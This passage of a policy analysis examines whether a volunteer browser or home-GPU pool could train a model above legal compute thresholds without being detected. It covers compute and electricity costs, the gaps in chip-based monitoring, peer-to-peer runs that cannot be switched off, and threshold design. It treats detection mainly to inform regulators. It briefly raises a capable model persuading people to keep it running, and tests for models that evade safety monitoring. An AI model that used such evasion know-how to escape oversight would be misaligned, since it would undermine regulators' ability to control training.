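Coinhive is a closer comparison because it used browsers. Its pool was equivalent to 58,000 to 292,000 browsers mining continuously. The smallest case in the first table needs about 3.9 million browsers computing at once, which is 13 to 66 times as many, and each would have to supply a graphics chip rather than a CPU.

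To recruit 39 million volunteers, organisers would have to reach between 390 and 770 million people at the participation rates of 5 to 10 per cent in the studies that Anderson cites. Those rates look too high, so organisers would probably have to reach even more.

### Folding@home's peak as a training run

Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home at its peak could have supported a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is the published speed of 2.43 exaFLOP/s multiplied by 100 days. At the same speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 476 days.

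Folding@home's published speed is an upper bound on its speed for training. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020) put it at about 15 times the speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, but that figure includes an x86 conversion that roughly doubles it. The conversion, described in Folding@home's *FLOPS*, counts an exponential on a graphics chip as 20 operations and a square root as 15, but training uses few of either.

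The table removes the conversion, then the machines that were no longer active, and finally the losses from dividing a training run.

| Speed used | FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published peak | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48 days | 476 days |
| Without the x86 conversion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| Peak by the three-day count, without the conversion | 5.3 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 7 months | 6 years |
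| The same, with e = 0.3 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2 years | 20 years |

The last two rows may be too low, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow devices. If the real machines were three times as fast, the pool could have matched a datacentre run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight months, provided it stayed at its peak throughout and most of its graphics cards had enough memory for their part of the model.

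By October 2025, Folding@home's speed had fallen from its peak to 12.9 petaFLOP/s without the conversion, about 1 per cent of the figure in the second row. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 25 years, even with no losses.

### Electricity and who pays for it

Volunteers pay for the electricity, so the organisers may not notice how much the run uses. A plausible assumption is that a processor draws 20 watts more when computing than when idle, since many laptop processors are designed to draw 15 to 28 watts under sustained load.

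With e = 0.3, the pool has to perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to get 10^25 useful FLOP. At 20 gigaFLOP/s, that takes 1.7 × 10^15 seconds of processor time, or about 460 billion hours. At 20 watts, it uses about 9 terawatt-hours, slightly more than a one-gigawatt power station can produce in a year. A run of 10^26 useful FLOP would use about 93 terawatt-hours.

Household electricity prices vary widely between countries, but at an illustrative 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10^25 FLOP run would cost volunteers about $1.9 billion in total. Each of the 1.9 billion volunteers would pay about a dollar, so few would have much reason to object. However, the total is more than 250 times the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated it costs to rent datacentre chips for a run of this size.

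Graphics chips use far less electricity for the same work. If each draws an extra 50 watts while running at 1 teraFLOP/s, the total falls to about 0.46 terawatt-hours. That electricity costs $93 million, or $2.40 per volunteer. The total bill is still 13 times the price of renting the chips.

Datacentres are much more efficient than either. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If that took 100 days, the site would use about 8 gigawatt-hours for every 10^25 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the processor pool would use. About 2,900 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days, the same time as the 39 million browsers.

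These estimates count only the extra electricity used for computing. A volunteer who left a computer on overnight for the project would also pay for the electricity used by the screen, memory and other parts that would otherwise have been off.

### What would change the answer

A longer run needs fewer browsers. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 11 million browsers if the run lasted a year, or 3.5 million if it lasted three years, instead of 39 million. Total electricity use stays the same because the pool does the same amount of arithmetic. But the pool has to stay that size throughout the run. If browsers stayed in the project for seven months on average, as SETI@home's computers may have done, the organisers would have to replace the whole pool about five times in three years.

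Installed programs on home graphics cards would make a much bigger difference. Suppose a card sustains 30 teraFLOP/s, less than a third of the RTX 5090's peak for ordinary arithmetic, and runs 90 per cent of the time. With e = 0.3, about 143,000 such cards could match a datacentre run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 1.4 million could match one of 10^26. The figure of 143,000 is about half the number of graphics cards that Zimmerman and colleagues counted at Folding@home's peak, though most of those were much slower.

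Coordination would then replace the number of machines as the main obstacle, since Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time. The cost to each volunteer would also be harder to ignore. A card drawing 300 watts would use about 650 kilowatt-hours over the 100 days, or $130 of electricity. The total electricity bill would be about $19 million, less than three times the cost of renting datacentre chips.

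Payment could attract people with such cards and keep them connected. Epoch AI calculates that the $30 billion Bitcoin miners invested for profit would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, 300 times the EU threshold.

Paying people to keep a browser tab open makes much less sense, because electricity alone for the 39 million browsers would cost the organiser $93 million, while the same job costs about $7 million in a datacentre. An organiser would choose the browser pool only if avoiding the datacentre were worth more than $86 million to them.

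## What monitoring would see

For the extra cost of a browser pool, organisers would mainly get to stay out of datacentre records. Most proposals for monitoring AI training rely on finding large numbers of AI chips in one building, under one owner or on one customer's bill, and home computers running a web page fit none of these descriptions. But tens of millions of people would have to know about a pool of tens of millions of browsers. The fifth premise, that monitoring would not detect the pool, is therefore much more plausible if regulators only track chips than if they also follow the news.

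### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud companies already collect much of what a regulator would want to know about a rented training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip type, hours of use, the network between chips, and power and bandwidth use, which companies record for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. Software can use such data to recognise training without seeing the customer's code. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and each company can see only its own machines.

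Know-your-customer checks would add the customer's identity and purpose to these records. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a datacentre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule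 is meant to stop companies from using datacentres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

Volunteers would not appear in any of these checks because they use their own computers. Their coordinator would probably rent servers, but handing out work and collecting results takes few AI chips, so a rule about large amounts of AI computing would not apply. But if a reinforcement learning project followed INTELLECT-2 and did a fifth of its computing on central machines, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need several hundred H100s for 100 days, and a cloud company would have a record of them.

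The company hosting the servers would also notice the traffic. If 39 million browsers each visited once a day and downloaded the 3 gigabytes needed to join a run with a 250-million-parameter model, the project would have to send out 117 petabytes a day, or about 11 terabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 times the capacity of the internet connection that SETI@home outgrew.

### Registers, power meters and satellites

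A register of large computing sites would show a regulator where the chips are before a run begins. Executive Order 14110 required reports on such sites in the United States until it was revoked, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a register of much smaller ones. A home with one laptop would not be on either list.

Power use can reveal an unregistered site. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Electricity companies already meter large buildings, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared datacentre. Neither method alone can distinguish AI training from weather modelling or other heavy computing, and no published study has measured how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

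A browser pool would use far more electricity than BLOOM's training did, but the increase would be too small to stand out on any one meter. If each browser's graphics chip drew an extra 50 watts for 2.4 hours a day, 39 million browsers would use about 4.7 million kilowatt-hours a day, 1,300 times as much as BLOOM. Each home would use an extra 0.12 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly enough to boil a kettle. The heat would be just as spread out, so it wouldn't show up in satellite images.

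### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, a US bill intended to stop smuggling to China, would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips that reveal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says people from NVIDIA told him privately that the company could meet them.

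The bill has a good chance of becoming law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the bill is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export control bills. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week.

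Tracking would take longer to start. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require tracking. The department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the auditors arrive.

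That version covers advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not affect an ordinary laptop. Even for a chip it does cover, a location check shows only where the chip is, so a graphics card could pass every check while training a model.

A meter inside the chip could count the computation directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and the chips' owners can access them through the chip's own software. Tamper-resistant meters don't yet exist even as working prototypes. By one estimate in the paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. These proposals are for AI accelerators in datacentres. To detect a browser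 pool, governments would also have to require meters in laptops and phones, and they would need a way to add up the readings from millions of owners.

### Reports from developers and insiders

The compute thresholds now in law rely mostly on developers to report themselves. No automatic check would catch a pool coordinator who ignored this duty, but none would catch a company that ignored it while training in its own datacentre either.

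Outsiders could check a volunteer project more easily than they could check a company. Volunteer projects tend to publish their progress, and the numbers on CrowdGPT's website are enough to estimate its training compute. A regulator who doubted the published numbers could join as a volunteer and examine the work the server sends out.

Whistleblowers matter most where only a few insiders know what is happening. In a volunteer pool, only one of several million participants would have to write to a regulator. California's SB 53 protects employees who deal with serious safety risks at frontier developers if they report a danger. It probably would not cover volunteers, since they are not employees, but they would have less to lose than someone whose salary depends on the developer. The organizers might still keep some things secret, such as their plans for the finished model, and an insider's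 report about those would be as valuable as it is in a company.

### What a browser pool shows to everyone

A project that needs 39 million volunteers has to advertise to hundreds of millions of people. Even a three-year run would need about 3.5 million browsers at a time, more than three times as many devices as Folding@home had during the pandemic, when technology news sites covered its growth week by week.

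The appeal for volunteers has to direct people to a web address, which has a registered name and a hosting company. Browsers allow WebGPU only on encrypted pages, so the site also needs a security certificate, which issuers record in public logs. The page then has to contact the coordinating servers, and anyone who opens it can see which servers those are.

Visitors also receive the code, which specialists can analyse, although WebAssembly is harder to read than ordinary JavaScript. A program that trains a language model looks very different from one that plays a video. Researchers found and measured Coinhive's mining pool from outside, even though most of its visitors did not know they were part of it.

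Browser makers could go further and block the page. A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers people use, and Firefox has blocked known mining scripts by default since 2019. The companies might be reluctant to block a page that people had opened to volunteer, and a determined volunteer could switch to another browser. But a pool that depends on casual visitors would lose most of them if Chrome showed a warning before loading the page.

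A browser pool would therefore be almost invisible to hardware monitoring but very hard to keep secret. Better chip tracking would not help regulators find it, whereas an official with a reason to look could find it by reading a web page. A project with eight contributors, like CrowdGPT, could run for months without any regulator hearing of it, but one large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP could not.

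A project that used programs installed on home graphics cards would attract somewhat less attention, because about 143,000 fast cards could do the same work if somebody solved the coordination problem. It would still have to recruit volunteers on that scale from gaming forums and hobbyist groups, which journalists and regulators also read.

### The dispute over decentralised training

Researchers and policy writers disagree about how far decentralised training weakens compute governance, partly because they are considering different machines. Dean Ball's 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, is mostly about datacentres. Ball argues that the rules apply only above a set amount of computing because checking every cloud customer would be a huge burden. A developer could therefore divide a run among several datacentres and stay below the limit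 at each. Ball did not know whether this would work across datacentres with different owners. The Covenant-72B training run has since shown that it can, using about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. Ball mentions a run like Folding@home's as the most extreme case and calls it unlikely.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposing view. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication in 2025 that only about a dozen companies own datacentres that could supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track what these companies buy, and cloud companies could share information about customers who divide their work. Long fibre-optic links between sites would also require construction that is easy to spot.

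This argument works for the largest models but is weaker at the EU threshold. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, and about 0.02 per cent of them could reach that threshold in 100 days. Far more than a dozen companies own that many chips. Low-communication training also reduces the need for special fibre links. Transformer itself warned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make large sites and fibre construction less reliable signs.

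Kryś and colleagues are more worried about developers splitting work among cloud companies, which they call compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. They think investigators might detect it from how much data groups of chips exchange and which addresses they contact, but only if cloud companies share what they know. In their view, customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly. The November 2026 export rule partly addresses the problem by adding up computing across datacentres that work as a unified whole, but it applies only to customers based in certain countries and depends on what the chip supplier knows.

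All of this concerns datacentre chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines the case of a well-funded developer with AI chips at many small sites, which is probably a more serious gap than any browser pool. The paper recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

Ordinary computers get much less attention in this debate. The Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of them was "almost impossible", because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI was later more hopeful about training over slow connections, and said that if enforcement depends on training happening in large datacentres, regulation can only affect models too large for decentralised projects to train. On the evidence so far, that limit is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the scale of Covenant-72B,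 and even that run used datacentre chips. For browsers alone, the limit is several orders of magnitude lower.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that AI is an outgrowth of computers, networks, data and software in general rather than a separate technology, so proposals to govern it are often unworkable or would give some authority extraordinary power. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* examines five such proposals and concludes that governing AI in this sense "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

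Of all these arguments, Mueller's applies most directly to browsers. A government that wanted its hardware monitoring to cover a browser pool would have to watch every laptop and phone, which would be a huge intrusion to guard against a very unlikely training run. Regulators can instead deal with the project through its web page and organisers. Mueller's objection is weaker against datacentre monitoring, which concerns a small number of very expensive chips that most people will never own. Rules about uses apply only once somebody is using the model, which may be too late if the danger comes from publishing the weights.

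### Stopping a run that has no operator

A regulator who finds a browser pool can act against several parties. The coordinator can shut down the servers, the hosting company can disconnect them, and the domain registrar can suspend the web address. If any of them is in a country that refuses to help, browser makers and internet providers elsewhere can block the page. The regulator's legal grounds are less certain. The thresholds now in law attach duties to a model but do not ban its training, so a regulator might have no grounds to act against a coordinator who met those duties.

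The harder case is a peer-to-peer run on installed software. In the design Kryś and colleagues describe, the machines themselves assign the work, check one another's results and merge their updates. If some fail, the rest reorganise and bring in replacements. Such a run might be widely known, even to the police, without anyone being able to switch it off.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers the difficulty of shutting a model down the most serious long-term risk of the kind of training that Long's own company, Pluralis, is developing. A few people can order a datacentre to cut the power, but a model on a peer-to-peer network keeps running as long as enough machines to hold it stay online. To stop it, nearly all the participants would have to leave within a short time. If they earn money from the model, they have a reason to stay,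 and newcomers have a reason to replace anyone who leaves. A very capable model might also persuade people to join.

Long nevertheless thinks this kind of training would reduce risk overall, because the design and training data would be public and no single company would control the result. This openness would help outsiders spot a dangerous run but not stop it.

Training is easier to interrupt than Long's description of a finished model suggests. In Pluralis's tests, training suffered when about 15 per cent of the machines were missing from the averaging, so authorities could start with the largest contributors and would not need to remove everyone. Participants' machines need one another's internet addresses, or a relay's, to exchange work, so an investigator who joined the network could begin to identify the participants. Going after thousands of people in dozens of countries would still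 be slow, and many would have broken no law.

Authorities could also sabotage the run. Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could spend large sums to join repeatedly and contribute bad updates. This would work only if the network checked only a sample of contributions. If checks were nearly perfect and took little computing power, Long thinks the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting communications. That would cut off everyone else who used the same connections, so a government seems unlikely to do it for anything short of a catastrophe.

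Authorities have not yet faced this situation with a large run. Pluralis-8B and CrowdGPT both relied on their organisers' own machines, and someone always has to serve the web page that a browser pool runs from.

Size is another obstacle. Long argues that volunteers alone cannot match centralised training, since the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would together be nearly 300 times as fast as Folding@home at its peak. A peer-to-peer network would have to pay its participants to get anywhere near that, and payment would give authorities a target, such as the exchanges where participants turn their rewards into ordinary money.

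If the run finishes anyway, authorities can still try to limit how people use the model. Kryś and colleagues note that running an advanced model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in large datacentres, and governments can regulate the companies that own them. Governments would lose that option if a network both trained and ran its model on participants' machines. In Long's proposed design, no participant could extract the full model for less than the cost of training it again, so the model would disappear if enough machines went offline. A volunteer project would more likely publish the weights for anyone to download, and shutting down the network would not remove the downloaded copies.

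## Whether a threshold-sized run still marks a frontier model

The sixth premise is that a browser pool that passed a compute threshold unnoticed would produce the kind of model the threshold is meant to catch. Otherwise, the evasion would not matter. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most compute to train. If strong models now take less, a pool might produce a worrying one without reaching the threshold. But a small company might do the same with rented chips, and it would not need a browser pool.

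### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The best evidence that strong models need less compute than the thresholds assume comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

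The figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after a model has learned to predict text. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) attributes this detail to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. California and New York also count post-training, so most of the year's Claude models are probably not "frontier models" under either state's law. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if at least one of its models passed 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models did. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks some of them used less than 10^26.

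Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities mostly to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because developers find better methods by running experiments, which take a lot of compute. A company may need enormous computing power for those experiments even if the final training run uses little.

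### How well compute predicts capability

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Scaling laws connect compute to capability through this loss, so evidence that loss predicts capability poorly also weakens the case for using compute to predict it.

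*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

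GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3 scores 12 points higher on tests. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model while barely changing its pretraining loss. The comparison is rough because the models were tested under different settings, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The article also reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability gains have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

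A threshold on total training compute accounts for reinforcement learning better than a limit on loss would, because it includes the compute used in that stage. But it counts every FLOP equally, even if a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more capability than one of pretraining.

### The same result for less compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed result as methods improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

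Tests for language models rarely stay useful that long, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models took some of the same tests, the formula can place all of them on one scale, even those with no test in common. Researchers can then compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

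At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. That is less than a third of the EU threshold. The table shows how many browsers a pool would need for the same result if each ran at 1 teraFLOP/s for a tenth of the time over 100 days and 30 per cent of the work was useful.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same result | Browsers needed |
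|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 390 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 64 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 11 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 300,000 |

A pool could therefore become more capable without growing. After accounting for losses, Folding@home's pool at its pandemic peak could have matched a datacentre run of about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a 100-day run on a pool of that speed could, about two years and five months from now, match what a 10^26 FLOP run achieves today.

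The sixfold rate may be too high for a pool. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that slower rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, well above the EU threshold.

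Part of the difference may come from the size of the runs. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run and did not test post-training. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods do little for small runs, or even harm them, but help more as runs get larger. A pool that trains with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore gain less from such a method than a company that uses it at 10^26 FLOP.

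Cheaper training helps people who rent chips even more than it helps browser pools. About 800 H100s could perform 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days for roughly $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The 11 million browsers would use about $26 million of electricity for the same job. If strong models become this cheap to train, the thresholds will miss many developers who don't use browser pools.

### The frontier moves too

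A pool that took two years to match today's best models would then be two years behind the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the pool's model would be about two such gaps behind. It could be further behind, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

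Companies with datacentres also tend to use new methods first, because they invent many of them and don't have to publish them. Even if a pool got every new method immediately, a sixfold gain in efficiency would help both equally and leave the pool just as far behind. If the companies' training runs also grew fivefold a year, Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the frontier, the gap in compute would be 25 times as wide after two years. Kaplan's disclosure casts some doubt on that growth rate, because it showed that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute. But Anthropic can afford to grow. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

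A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have improved. The right threshold therefore depends on which models regulators want to cover. If they want only the most advanced ones, they may need to raise the threshold as training runs grow. They need to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability.

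Lowering the threshold soon brings in many more developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017. Most of their developers pose little danger, but regulators would have to spend time on all of them.

Efficiency gains are a particular problem for international agreements that cap training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about two and a half years developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP models while staying within the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements, because they rely on governments monitoring every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If the best models still need more than 10^26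 FLOP, governments have more time, but efficiency gains would reduce that time each year.

### What the final training run leaves out

Training the finished model takes only part of the compute used to develop it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in that quarter. Some of the remaining spending goes on running models for customers, but much of a developer's research compute goes into experiments that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that could help the public follow AI progress, one of which is how the company divides its compute.

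Volunteers could help with small, independent experiments, such as Patel and Han's training runs, which covered many combinations of methods and data. A browser at 1 teraFLOP/s would need about 116 days of continuous computing for one of their largest runs, while a home graphics card at 30 teraFLOP/s could finish it in about four days. Small experiments therefore suit volunteers with installed programs much better than they suit visitors to a web page. But a method that works well only in large runs has to be tested in one, and a pool would then face the same problems of memory, communication and churn as in the final training run.

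Better data helped more than better models in Patel and Han's tests, but the organisers of a browser pool would have to choose and clean the data themselves or use a collection that someone else had published. They would also need people who could design experiments, notice when training was going wrong and write the tasks for reinforcement learning. Skilled volunteers might do this work, as they do in many open-source projects, but recruiting millions of browsers would not make skilled people easier to find.

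Post-training matters most when comparing a pool with a large company. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A pool that performed 10^25 useful FLOP but did no post-training might therefore produce a model only as capable as one that a company trained with 3 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP and then improved in these ways.

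If the pool published its weights, however, other people could do the post-training. The same estimates imply that the improved model could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The article therefore suggests that regulators set some thresholds lower to leave a margin for later improvements, particularly for open models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

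### Updating the threshold

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI and RAND, argues for keeping compute thresholds despite these problems. Regulators can still use a threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend, provided they update it as methods improve.

Updates may need to be fast, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold lowered to match would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months. The article suggests that the US Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force before taking public comments. Congress could also set a fixed interval for reviews, since a survey of federal agencies found that they were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear timetable.

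The EU has a quicker procedure than California for changing its threshold. The European Commission can make the change itself, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The California Department of Technology sends yearly recommendations to the legislature, which would then have to act on them. For its first report, the department accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The department must also favour definitions that let developers work out before training whether the law will cover them. A compute threshold meets that requirement better than a test of the finished model.

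### Triggers based on capability or spending

A law could instead cover models that pass certain capability tests. This would catch a dangerous model regardless of how little compute it took or who trained it. Kaplan proposes something similar for coordination between AI companies. According to Faisal, the plan combines a capability score after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the results.

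Capability tests have drawbacks as a legal trigger. A single score can hide a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Test results could also come too late. If a volunteer project published its weights as soon as training ended, regulators would have no time to act on a result unless they had tested unfinished versions, and those tests might miss abilities that other people could add through post-training.

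Lawmakers could also base duties on the developer's size or spending. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any organisation that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. That would include a company like Anthropic even if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The $5 million minimum is also fairly low, since at Heim and Koessler's prices it would rent enough chips for only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

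A spending test could exempt a browser pool, though, as the cost test in the original RAISE Act might have done. Lawmakers could count donated computing at its market price, but they would then have to estimate how much computing the pool had done, which is most of the work of applying a compute threshold.

Lawmakers could also cover any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a spending test. This would include a volunteer project that passes the compute threshold with almost no money, and a rich company that trains strong models with less than 10^26 FLOP.
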